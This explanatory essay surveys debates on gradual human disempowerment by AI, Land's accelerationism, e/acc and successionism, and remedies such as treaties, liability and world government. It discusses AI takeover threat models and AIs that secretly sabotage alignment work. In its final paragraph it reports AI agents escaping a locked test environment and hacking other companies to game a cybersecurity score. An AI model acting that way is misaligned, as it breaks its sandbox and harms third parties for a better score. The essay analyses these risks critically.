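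Davidson tried to put the argument in its most convincing form, and selection has a much larger role in his version. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several parts of the world, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models for customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they have pursuits of their own that people would, on reflection, consider worthless. Customers who let their AIs act freely get ahead of those who don't, and adopt beliefs that justify it. They might say that making paperclips may be a good use of resources if an AI wants to do it. They prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who see the danger start fewer AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still only a "maybe".

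### How this differs from Hendrycks's argument

In Hendrycks's 2023 paper, competition selects among AIs and the danger comes from selfish ones, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* competition acts mainly on companies, policies, habits and beliefs. On the second account, people could lose power even if every company and ministry used the same AI model, and that model followed instructions and had no interest in its own survival. People would hand over one task after another for reasons that made sense at the time, so the AI wouldn't have to seize anything. Critch's production web is closer to this account than Hendrycks's paper is, but its companies have objectives that conflict with human survival.

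Hendrycks has since written something very similar. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he co-wrote, describes managers who give decisions to AIs because refusing would put them at an immediate economic disadvantage. The AIs don't have to be selfish here either, and nobody intends to surrender authority. Eventually people lose the skills to take it back, and switching the AIs off would be as damaging as switching off the power grid.

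### Would people with honest AI advisers let it happen?

In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised an objection that a co-author called obvious and admitted the paper hadn't directly addressed. Greenblatt argued that if engineers can make an AI that reliably does what a particular person wants, at little extra cost, then shareholders, board members and officials will ask their AIs whether they are about to lose power, and act on the answer to keep it. He thinks this requires no agreement among rivals, since each person only has to protect their own position.

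One reply in the thread was that asking for advice takes too long. If an AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours for a real one will lose business, and leaders who insist on it will lose their jobs. Greenblatt answered that people needn't check every decision. They could let a loyal AI run everything and still control its purpose. Carlsmith similarly separates labor from the values that direct it.

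The author who had called the objection obvious accepted that loyal AIs might be enough. He thought the main question was how hard it would be for rivals to agree on a way out of a race. People may be fine if agreement is easy, but if it is hard, they might keep racing even though they see the danger.

The reply about whom the AIs would serve seems harder to answer. Kulveit expects the most capable AIs to come from powerful companies and governments, so they wouldn't personally represent ordinary people. One author imagined a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first and others want domestic interests first, so it gets a muddle of both. Factions keep editing the instructions, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, with everyone else permanently on the margins. Another comment describes a person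 asking a government-approved AI how to avoid disempowerment. The AI politely explains that the government needs massive reform, that it can't legally help with that, and that it could offer mental health advice instead.

Greenblatt agreed that aligning AIs to a target badly out of line with humanity could cause an existential catastrophe. But he didn't believe that very powerful people would wait to ask for advice until their own organizations had deluded them. His objection is therefore strong for people at the top but much weaker for everyone else, who may have no loyal AI to ask or no power to act on its advice.

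Another researcher in the thread, Steven Byrnes, suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that satisfies people's preferences won't make them any wiser, because people sometimes prefer not to think about unpleasant things. Someone who doesn't want to question a cherished belief may get an AI that doesn't challenge it. If half the relevant leaders let their AIs negotiate a treaty to end a dangerous race, but the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

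A commenter replied with Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, arguing that people who listen to good advice will keep their influence even if the rest lose theirs. If only 1% listen, humanity's control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but not to zero, and the 1% could help the others. This argument works for investing and saving, but as Byrnes pointed out, it doesn't work for treaties, because a few holdouts can keep a race going.

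### Owners, voters and kings

Davidson's main objection is that the $950 that workers no longer spend in the example above would still go to people. Without wages, all income goes to the machines' owners, who are people and could have AIs invest it for them. If AIs did earn wages, people could tax those wages at more than 50%. Competition doesn't require AIs to own anything, because an owner can let an AI make money unsupervised and still keep the profits.

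On this view, automation would concentrate power among a few people rather than take it from everyone. Davidson can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if their AIs told them the truth. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He thinks scenarios in which technical alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power are coherent, but guesses they are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

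Kulveit replied that people can own or rule something in name only. The British tax authority still collects revenue for the king, but he no longer has a real say in how much to collect and can't spend it himself. Duvenaud similarly pointed to the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but largely missed out on the new industrial wealth.

A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I of England, who fought Parliament, and Louis XVI of France were both beheaded, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew about these executions. The history looks more like a few violent takeovers followed by peaceful surrenders elsewhere. The aristocrats also lost power to other people, who had ambitions of their own. These examples are good evidence that formal power can become empty, but not that nobody will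 notice or resist.

Voters could also resist. One skeptic in the LessWrong discussion asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. He asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible and no shareholder, dictator or corrupt official ends up in charge. One of the authors had already told him that serious disempowerment was possible without any of his assumptions failing fully, though the one about AI rights would probably start to fail first. That reply didn't provide the story he wanted, and without one, the claim that all humans would lose power remains much weaker than the claim that most would.

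Drago and Laine make only the weaker claim, predicting the disempowerment of "the vast majority of humanity". They expect today's elites to stay in place because other people will no longer be able to rise through talent. Davidson's objection doesn't apply to this claim, and he calls the paper's account of it a new route to concentrated power. Power could concentrate this way without a coup if the people at the top let markets and competition take their course.

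### Does the argument need misaligned AI after all?

Davidson also argues that scenarios where everyone loses power usually rely on somewhat misaligned AI. The AIs must be loyal enough not to take over by force, but not loyal enough to warn people and defend their interests. He doubts this would last, because companies would have millions of AIs working on alignment for years at more than 100 times human speed. Reasonably well-aligned AIs would help improve each new generation, while AIs that secretly sabotaged the work would present the ordinary problem of AI takeover.

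Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants, and settles conflicts among the developer's wishes without gross errors, he thinks the argument works with aligned AI. If it means that an AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that the outcome requires misalignment. Davidson said that even with the first, weaker kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AIs that seek power.

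The definition settles part of this dispute, and it might have done the same when Critch and Christiano argued about companies whose AIs serve their shareholders. It doesn't settle which AIs developers have an incentive to build. A developer that knows how to build an AI loyal to its users may still build one loyal to the developer, or to the government that buys it.

Davidson also questions the value judgment, arguing that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AIs could be a grave mistake. This is a fair objection to treating every handover as a loss. But people who depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the AIs are in the same position as the citizens of a generous oil state, who live well for as long as the ruler chooses.

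### Can people wait and respond later?

Davidson thinks people can wait to act because the process would be slow, and once it has begun they will understand the problem better and have better AI to help them. A coup, by contrast, might leave no time to respond.

Kulveit thinks waiting is harmful because, by the time superintelligent AI exists, weaker AIs will already have changed the institutions that build it and made them less dependent on people. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which describes a possible future around 2049, adds that governments rush to provide relief in emergencies, such as the visible collapse of an industry, while nobody deals with the slow decline in people's economic role. In that future, elections continue, but representatives increasingly approve whatever the algorithms recommend. The paper explains how this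 neglect could happen but doesn't show that it will.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, as though no one would seriously resist the slide into disaster. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers of the Swing Riots, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects people who depend on the AI industry for a living to form one political bloc and those it pushes aside to form another. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

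He is right that the paper underrates resistance, and conflict could well change the course of events. But his examples illustrate the paper's point about bargaining power. A writers' strike would barely affect a studio that didn't need writers. The Luddites had little lasting effect on the spread of machines. Regional differences would help only as long as the stricter regions could keep up with the others economically and militarily. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early on, when people are still useful but have the least reason to be alarmed.

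### Measuring human influence

A good measure of human influence could warn people in time, but nobody has one yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes formal authority from effective influence, which it represents as a number from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence). It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. The number is a conceptual shorthand with no procedure for calculating it. It also doesn't show how influence is distributed among people, so it isn't enough to determine whether a world run by a dozen executives counts as human control.

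*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, has a narrower scope. It measures how far real conversations with AI assistants could leave a person "situationally disempowered", for example by giving them false beliefs about reality. Some users treated the AI as an authority, and some asked it to script personal decisions that depended on their own values, then seemed to follow the script word for word. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, though the cause is uncertain.

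This is the first large study of its kind, and it gives some support to the worry about culture. But it is about individuals, and people can have accurate beliefs and still have no influence on the state, as is the case for many citizens of dictatorships.

To detect the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear, researchers would need to measure how much institutions change when what people want changes. Suppose that when public support for a policy rises from 20% to 80%, the chance that the government adopts it rises from 30% to 60%. If, a decade later, the same rise in support moved the chance only from 44% to 46%, citizens would have lost most of their influence over policy, even if they still voted and were happy with the results.

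## Accelerationists who welcome selection by machines and markets

Kulveit and his co-authors want people to keep control of their institutions. Accelerationists also expect competition to favor whatever grows fastest, but they want to speed up that competition or leave it unchecked, and some are content for machines to replace humanity. The most influential accelerationist is Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s.

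### Capital as an intelligence

Land gave his best-known talk, "Meltdown", at a conference in 1994. According to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a *New Yorker* profile republished by the site Kritik Bakış, few people understood it at the time. He described markets that learn to manufacture intelligence while politics tries to gain control, and predicted that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". According to Epoch Magazine, Land treats trade, empires and laws as surface effects of a loop in which economic and technical change amplify each other.

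Land described the loop in more detail in "Teleoplexy", a 2014 essay in the anthology *#ACCELERATE#*, edited by Mackay and Avanessian. People build up capital when they make better tools with resources they could have consumed. Better tools raise output, which leaves more resources for making tools. The loop grows explosively unless something holds it back, so Land expects modern government to consist largely of controlling that growth, much as a governor keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

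Markets select firms and machines by directing investment towards those that score well on productivity, competitiveness and asset value, and away from others. Land thinks prices could eventually steer money into automation, self-replication and self-improving AI without anyone guiding the process. Tools would then exist mainly to make better tools. He equates this process with intelligence, so he writes about capital as if it were a mind.

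Alexander's story of automated companies that trade steel and robots with each other has the same reversal of means and ends. He doubted that such a closed loop would form, partly because people would still own the shares. Land answers that the legal idea of ownership is "profoundly defective" and hides how far capital already runs itself. But he doesn't explain how shareholders would lose the power to spend their profits, which was also Davidson's question about gradual disempowerment. Prices also depend on what people with money want, so if the rich want beach houses, investment goes into building them, even if that does nothing to increase intelligence. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land, finds that he describes real tendencies of capitalism, but that contradictions in his account give good reason to doubt that capital can become independent of people.

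### Every other goal as a handicap

In blog posts from 2013 onwards, Land attacked the orthogonality thesis, which is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Land's argument, including the passages that Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes and disputes, runs roughly as follows:

1. Nature creates final goals only by turning something useful into an end in itself.
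2. Survival, efficiency, resources and creativity are useful for almost any goal. Intelligence is the most useful of all, because it improves the others.
3. An agent that protects some other goal spends effort that a rival could spend on becoming more intelligent.
4. Competition therefore removes agents whose final goal is anything other than more intelligence.
5. Nobody can judge this process from outside it, so people should side with intelligence.

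The first four steps are a prediction, and the fifth is about what people should want.

Pollack finds the first step plausible, since love and loyalty helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But goals that began as means can later work against whatever produced them, as when people who enjoy sex use birth control. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay that restates Land's case, argues instead that intelligence made human goals broader, so that an urge to explore the next valley became an urge to map the cosmic microwave background. It also notes that people still care about dinner and flirting. These examples are evidence that goals change as minds improve, but not that they all become the same goal.

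The prediction depends mostly on the third step. The 2026 essay describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that wants only paperclips. As its understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It would also have to refuse changes that made its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that didn't have this burden.

How much this handicap matters depends on whether it is fixed or grows with the AI's resources. Suppose an AI starts with 100 units of resources, and in each round it doubles whatever is left after protecting its goal. If protection uses one unit every round, the AI levels off at 98% of what an unburdened rival has. If protection uses 1% of its resources every round, the AI still has 61% as much as its rival after 50 rounds, when the rival has grown about a quadrillionfold. As with Shulman's patient space colonists,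 growth could run out before so small a handicap became decisive, so Land's argument requires a much larger one.

A reader of the 2026 essay also questioned whether the winners would be intelligent at all, since ants are enormously successful and huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That reply is convincing for ants but less so for simple software that could copy itself and steal useful methods from its competitors.

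The essay identifies permanent takeover as the crux, since an AI with a trivial goal might win once and then suppress every rival. The author answers that the winner would still need great intelligence to watch for threats, repair itself and police its descendants. But the AI could value intelligence only as a tool. With no rivals left, it would face no selection pressure against using its remaining resources to make paperclips.

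*The Obliqueness Thesis*, by Jessica Taylor, takes a position between Bostrom's and Land's. Taylor argues that real agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and goals, which stay fixed. Some goals change as understanding grows, but they needn't all move towards more intelligence. This seems the most reasonable of the three positions, because Land's argument that goals converge requires long competition and a large handicap.

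The 2026 essay lists evidence that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep their exact training targets, or agents with narrow goals that, in complex environments, regularly beat agents seeking intelligence. This makes it easier to test than Land's original posts.

### Effective accelerationism

In 2022, several pseudonymous writers founded a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Swarthy published the first post. In July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to give the movement a basis in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that "Beff Jezos" was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* reports that Verdon's company, Extropic, had raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware based on thermodynamics.

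Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter can rearrange itself to absorb and use energy. They conclude that the universe favors futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, waste heat). They treat evolution as a special case of this process, because living things do this and also copy themselves. In their view, intelligence helps living things find more energy, and capitalism directs resources to the companies that use them best. They argue that people should therefore follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations.

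*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* declares no particular allegiance to biological life and says intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. Some members of the movement, including Jezos, call themselves post-humanists. They compare people who want to keep the human form to people who once thought the Sun went around the Earth.

Jezos and bayeslord also say there is no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" AIs, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold, but offer no evidence for this. Bostrom described the opposite outcome, in which mindless outsourcers win by using cheaper unconscious modules.

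Jezos and bayeslord acknowledge a debt to Land, who cares about intelligence and expects nothing human to survive. But they also want consciousness to last and spread, so they would have reason to regret an outcome in which the winners were unconscious. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* similarly defended Jezos against the charge that he would accept an AI that killed everyone. The commenter wrote that Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and that the main disagreement is over whether markets align AI by themselves.

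### What the physics supports

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the movement's core idea as a principle of physics that favors ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. The equation behind it is much narrower. For a small system surrounded by material at a constant temperature, it says that

**probability of a path ÷ probability of the same path in reverse = e^(heat released ÷ thermal energy)**

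Here *e* is about 2.718, and thermal energy is the typical energy of random molecular motion at that temperature. The more heat a change releases, the harder it is to undo. A path that releases one unit of thermal energy is about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and one that releases ten units is about 22,000 times as likely.

But the equation compares each path with its own reverse, not with other paths. The system might still take the second path a thousand times as often as the first if the first has a high barrier. For example, graphite is the more stable form of carbon at ordinary pressure, yet diamonds last for ages because a high barrier makes the change to graphite so slow.

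England suggested that some systems with an outside supply of energy may settle into arrangements that absorb it well, because the changes that led there are hard to reverse. This is a reasonable hypothesis about matter under certain conditions, but it doesn't imply that the universe favors intelligence or that faster growth is more natural. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat far faster than a living forest does. The equation doesn't account for the possibility that the forest might one day support a civilization that uses even more energy.

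Jezos and bayeslord also cite Fisher's theorem, which is roughly that average fitness rises faster in a population whose members differ more in fitness. They infer that regulation slows progress by reducing variety. The theorem follows from the Price equation when fitness itself is the trait, because the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. In the earlier example with 100 careless and 900 careful agents, average growth rises from 1% to about 1.09% after one round. If half the agents had been careless at the start, the increase would have been almost three times as large. In both cases the whole increase comes from the spread of carelessness, so the growth that Fisher's theorem describes can come from traits that nobody wants.

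Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't determine what people should do. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who could cure someone's mother of cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. The doctor might be right about the chemistry, but that wouldn't be a reason to let her die.

### Andreessen's promise that the machines will serve people

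The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He borrowed Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine" and listed Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. He called for speeding up technology so that growth continues forever, and described deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder.

Unlike Land, Andreessen thinks technology and markets serve people. He writes that they may be the most pro-human thing there is, and he wants the human population to grow to perhaps 50 billion or more. Jezos and bayeslord want civilization to grow even if it stops being human, while Andreessen expects it to keep serving humans as it grows. He therefore rejects the selection argument's prediction and doesn't need to defend replacing people.

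His case has strong historical support, since markets and technology have made people much richer and longer-lived. But companies needed people as workers and customers throughout that period. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when that need disappears, and past growth provides little evidence about that.

### Their standing in 2025 and 2026

Land's politics moved far to the right after he left Warwick, and he attacked democracy in his 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment." D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that Land's vision of AI "seemed like fringe raving" until tech billionaires and far-right thinkers took it up. In October 2025, Tucker Carlson discussed Land's ideas about AI for nearly half an hour on his show.

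The *New Yorker* profile describes a party for Land in a San Francisco mansion, his first public appearance in the United States since 2016. The founder of the image-generating company Midjourney hosted about a hundred guests, many of them young. Several said they worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney. They seemed starstruck, but their questions didn't suggest they shared Land's politics. They asked what would happen next and whether there was any point in having children. One guest, the podcaster Justin Murphy, thought the evening proved that the Dark Enlightenment was over, because so much of what its followers wanted had already happened.

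Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* quotes Land as saying that "the acceleration isn't progress" and that politics has become a performance of breakdown. He considers optimism and pessimism irrelevant. He told Sobchak that people can't command the process but can cooperate with it instead of resisting.

Effective accelerationism left a less visible record in these two years than Land did. Verdon kept working on Extropic, which unveiled prototype hardware in October 2025. Anecdotes about parties and podcasts show that Land's ideas now reach people who build AI, but they don't show how many of those people agree with him.

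### From "will win" to "should win"

Bostrom anticipated the moral argument in 2004. He imagined someone who expects a bad evolutionary future but does nothing to prevent it because they think the fitter agents deserve the world's resources more. He thought few people would say this openly, but suspected that related ideas, such as deference to the natural order, influence some people. He replied that if a plague killed every mammal, its victory would show that it was fitter but not that it was better.

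This refutes the general rule that whatever spreads is better. If accelerationists narrowed the rule to count only victories by more intelligent agents, they would be judging the winners by their intelligence, and winning would add nothing to that judgment. If a simple virus wiped out a brilliant civilization of machines, they would have to say that the worse side had won.

Accelerationists also predict that selection will produce machine successors while campaigning for that outcome, and these positions are in tension. If it will happen whatever anyone does, the campaign is unnecessary, but if it depends on what people do, they can try to choose a different outcome. Accelerationists could answer that only the timing is open, but they would still need to explain why sooner is better, especially for the people who would be replaced.

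A better accelerationist reply is that nobody can stand outside evolution to judge it. In the post "Hell-Baked", Land argues that everything people value came from an immensely long and merciless process of selection, and that whatever escapes this process decays. Human objections to selection are a product of it, but so is admiration for intelligence, so their shared origin is no reason to trust one and dismiss the other. Pollack adds that if nature sets no purposes for us, people are free to choose their own, and he chooses the health and happiness of human societies. Parents who learn why evolution made them love their children have no reason to stop, because where a value came from doesn't settle whether to keep it.

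Land tries to give intelligence a special status in "Will-to-Think". He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Refusing means trusting something above intelligence, which Land thinks is self-undermining because anyone who argues for it has to rely on thought. But relying on thought doesn't commit anyone to accepting every change a smarter mind would make. Gandhi could look for a safer pill, or think harder about his values first. In an AI takeover, moreover, the AI gains the intelligence instead of Gandhi, and he may not survive.

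In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani accuses Land of making his position immune to reasons. The charge fits this argument well, because Land treats any request for a reason to value something above intelligence as a concession to his side.

Accelerationists argue more convincingly when they warn about control. Jezos and bayeslord argue that planners rely on crude models of a chaotic world, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top affects everyone below. Uniform rules can also prevent experiments that would reveal something better. Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, adds that people will be too slow to respond coherently. These are serious objections to detailed central planning, and Bostrom himself warned that a singleton could become a permanent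 tyranny. But the objections don't show that unrestrained competition turns out well. Many useful rules also work without grand forecasts, just as a speed limit works without anyone predicting every journey.

As an alternative, Jezos and bayeslord like the idea of many small, partly digital states that compete for members and capital. If people can leave badly run states, competition would reward good government. But this works only as long as the states need people. Once machines do the work, the same competition could select for states that neglect their people.

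They also point out that humans wouldn't exist if every ancestral species had managed to prevent its own replacement. Hanson's view that AIs count as descendants has a similar appeal. But people tend to approve of the changes that produced them, and the species that lost out had no such reason to approve. The 2026 essay makes a better point by distinguishing a universe where humans are no longer central from one without any value. Minds quite unlike ours might create beauty and understanding, so we shouldn't assume that every successor would be worthless. But that doesn't show that the successors who win would be worth having.

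### Alexander's answer to Land

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander responds directly to Land, who uses the name "Gnon", a scrambled abbreviation of "Nature or Nature's God", for the reality that punishes societies that ignore its laws. Alexander treats Gnon as another name for Moloch, his own image for destructive competition. He agrees that societies that ignore competition may lose to those that don't. But he sees no reason to submit to it willingly, because staying competitive may require giving up more and more, until art, love and even consciousness are gone.

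Alexander admits that he wants humans, or something that respects them, to be in charge of the universe, so he hopes for a superintelligence with human values that could end the competition. He and Land largely agree about what unchecked competition would do. They disagree about the factual question of whether anything could stop it and about the question of values, whether anyone should want to. If Land is right that nothing could stop it, resistance would fail, but it would be a mistake only if he is also right that no one should want to stop it.

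### Why the belief might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit used selection to explain the spread of these beliefs themselves. "Successionism" is the view that AI should replace humanity, or that people should accept it if it does. In Kulveit's account, AI progress makes people uncomfortable. Those who build AI may fear that their work could end in catastrophe, and others may feel sad that machines will make human abilities obsolete. Believing that replacement is good, heroic or inevitable relieves this discomfort, so Kulveit expects cultural evolution to produce and spread such beliefs whether or not they are true.

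Some people already think humanity has done so much harm that it doesn't deserve to continue, others regard AIs as our children, and e/acc supporters appeal to the laws of physics. Nobody has to combine these ideas deliberately, because people will keep repeating the versions that comfort them most.

This plausibly explains why successionism might appeal to AI workers in particular, though testing the explanation would take a survey that compares them with equally well-informed people in other jobs. It means that successionism could become popular without its arguments getting any better, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. The same suspicion applies to warnings about AI, because frightening predictions also spread easily for reasons that have little to do with their truth.

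At the San Francisco party, the musician Grimes asked Land whether machines could serve human ends or would eat the universe. He predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". If he is right, people may eventually approve of being replaced, but their approval would mainly be evidence of how persuasive the AI was.

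## Whether anything short of a world authority can stop selection

Land thinks nothing can stop the competition, and Alexander hopes a superintelligence will. Bostrom thought in 2004 that only a singleton could stop it, because a country that gives up some growth to protect its values loses ground to countries that don't.

The strength of Bostrom's claim depends on what counts as a singleton. He includes a stable alliance of leading powers. A treaty would probably qualify too if it covered everything important and every major power reliably kept it. His claim is therefore partly true by definition, and it is more useful to ask how much countries would have to agree on, and how firmly.

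Assadi divides up the options more finely. Competition might not decide the future if there were a world government, strong coordination among independent states, or a defensive advantage so strong that states could ignore their rivals. If competition will decide the future unless at least one of these exists, then

**chance that competition decides the future ≥ chance of no world government × chance of no strong coordination × chance of no strong defensive advantage**

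The chance given to each remedy after the first assumes that the earlier ones are missing. Someone who gives each remedy a 50% chance must accept at least a 12.5% chance that competition decides the future. To get below 1%, they would need to be nearly 80% confident in each. Assadi adds that the estimate should be lower if humanity might die out or lose control to AI first.

The formula also assumes that unrestrained competition must lead to an outcome almost nobody would have chosen. That may be wrong if caring about something besides growth is as small a handicap as Shulman estimated it to be for space colonists.

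### Defenses strong enough to ignore competitors

Strong defenses are the clearest exception to Bostrom's claim, because they don't require anyone to agree. The farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere couldn't reach some remote islands until ships improved. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some people still live much as their ancestors did. Weapons can have the same effect. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery that threatens Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

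The advantage has to last, though. If a rival learned to block nuclear missiles, a small nuclear power could lose its protection, as the islanders did when ships came. A country that relied on its defenses during a period of rapid AI progress would be betting that no such invention was coming. Defenses also protect only what a country already has, not the unclaimed resources in space that Bostrom worried about. And they don't stop companies inside the country from competing with each other, although a government that doesn't fear invasion can safely regulate them.

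### Agreements on particular dangers

Countries can ban something without a common government. They greatly reduced their use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without one. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing without help from the state. They limited the number of licenses, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for the spots. Each boat then moved one spot a day, so nobody kept the best one.

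The fishers could enforce this themselves, because anyone who took the wrong spot would run into the boat that belonged there. A dangerous trait in an AI is much harder to see. Inspectors might use software to look for it, but they would have to trust the software. Assadi describes a contest in which programmers had to write an innocent-looking program for checking nuclear warheads before a country dismantled them. The winning program could pass an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for destroying weapons it still had.

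Even with perfect inspection, countries may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they settle without fighting and it gets 60% of the disputed territory. Nothing stops it from using its new strength to demand the rest. Similarly, a country that slowed its AI research under a treaty might be unable to catch up if the other side broke it.

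One proposal, originally made for climate treaties, is that countries pay a large deposit when they sign and lose it if they cheat. If cheating is worth $10 billion and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit has to be more than $20 billion to deter cheating, or more than $100 billion if they catch only one in ten. This could work for ordinary commercial advantages, but a government that expected superintelligence to give it control of the world might give up any deposit.

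Some writers expect advanced AIs to make binding agreements easily by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because an AI built like today's neural networks might understand its own workings no better than people understand their brains.

### Changing what pays

Governments can also leave a trait legal but make it unprofitable. If a fee cancelled the extra growth of careless AI agents, the covariance between carelessness and growth in the Price equation would be zero, and carelessness would stop spreading. The fee would have to apply everywhere the agents could move, and officials would have to be able to tell which agents are careless.

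Legal liability works similarly, but officials don't have to identify careless agents in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with AI laws. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

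One reason is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's average loss is at most $1 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 million a year to remove the risk, even though the benefit to society would be 500 times the cost.

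As a remedy, Critch prefers finding more cooperative ways for companies and AIs to deal with each other. Bostrom describes a self-enforcing moral code, a set of cooperative rules that selection itself could spread. Followers of the code favor each other, so once there are enough of them, others benefit from joining.

As an invented example, suppose following a code lowers a company's growth by two percentage points a year, while favorable treatment from other followers adds as much as five points, in proportion to the share of companies that follow it. Followers then grow faster than other companies only if they make up more than 40% of the total, so a code that starts above that share will take over and one that starts below it will die out.

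This remedy is attractive because it needs coordination mainly at the start. But followers have to recognize each other. A company that could fake its loyalty would get the favorable treatment without giving up the two points, so fakes would spread.

### The danger of a world authority

Bostrom concedes that a singleton could become a permanent tyranny, because it would have no neighbors to fall behind. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on other reasons such a regime might last. Its rulers would never see a better way of life elsewhere, and they could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes might threaten them.

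Bostrom thinks a world authority, which he calls a singleton, could leave most people's lives undisturbed. But by his definition it must be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy, so even one that did very little could start doing more whenever it chose. Reliable lie detectors could help independent states trust each other, but Bostrom expects surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to create, and thinks surveillance could help keep it in power forever.

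A world government might also fail to control selection for long enough. Even one that survived a million years before breaking up into rival states would have lasted for only a tiny part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

A narrow agreement that fails usually leaves countries where they started, whereas a world government that turns bad may be impossible to undo. This is a good reason to try narrow agreements first, though a weaker one if AI progress leaves time for only one attempt. Assadi also thinks coordination among states may be more promising than world government.

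### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The letter itself doesn't slow anyone or change what competition rewards, but the tools they ask for might make both possible.

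Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer a general slowdown. If the comparison holds, an agreement needs penalties. But some companies might be glad to slow down if they knew that their rivals would too, and then reliable inspection could be enough. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter partly because it helps everyone know that others see a possible need for coordination.

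Companies sometimes pause training even when their rivals don't. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. The incident led only to a pause at one company, whereas Bostrom expected disasters to build support for a world authority, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

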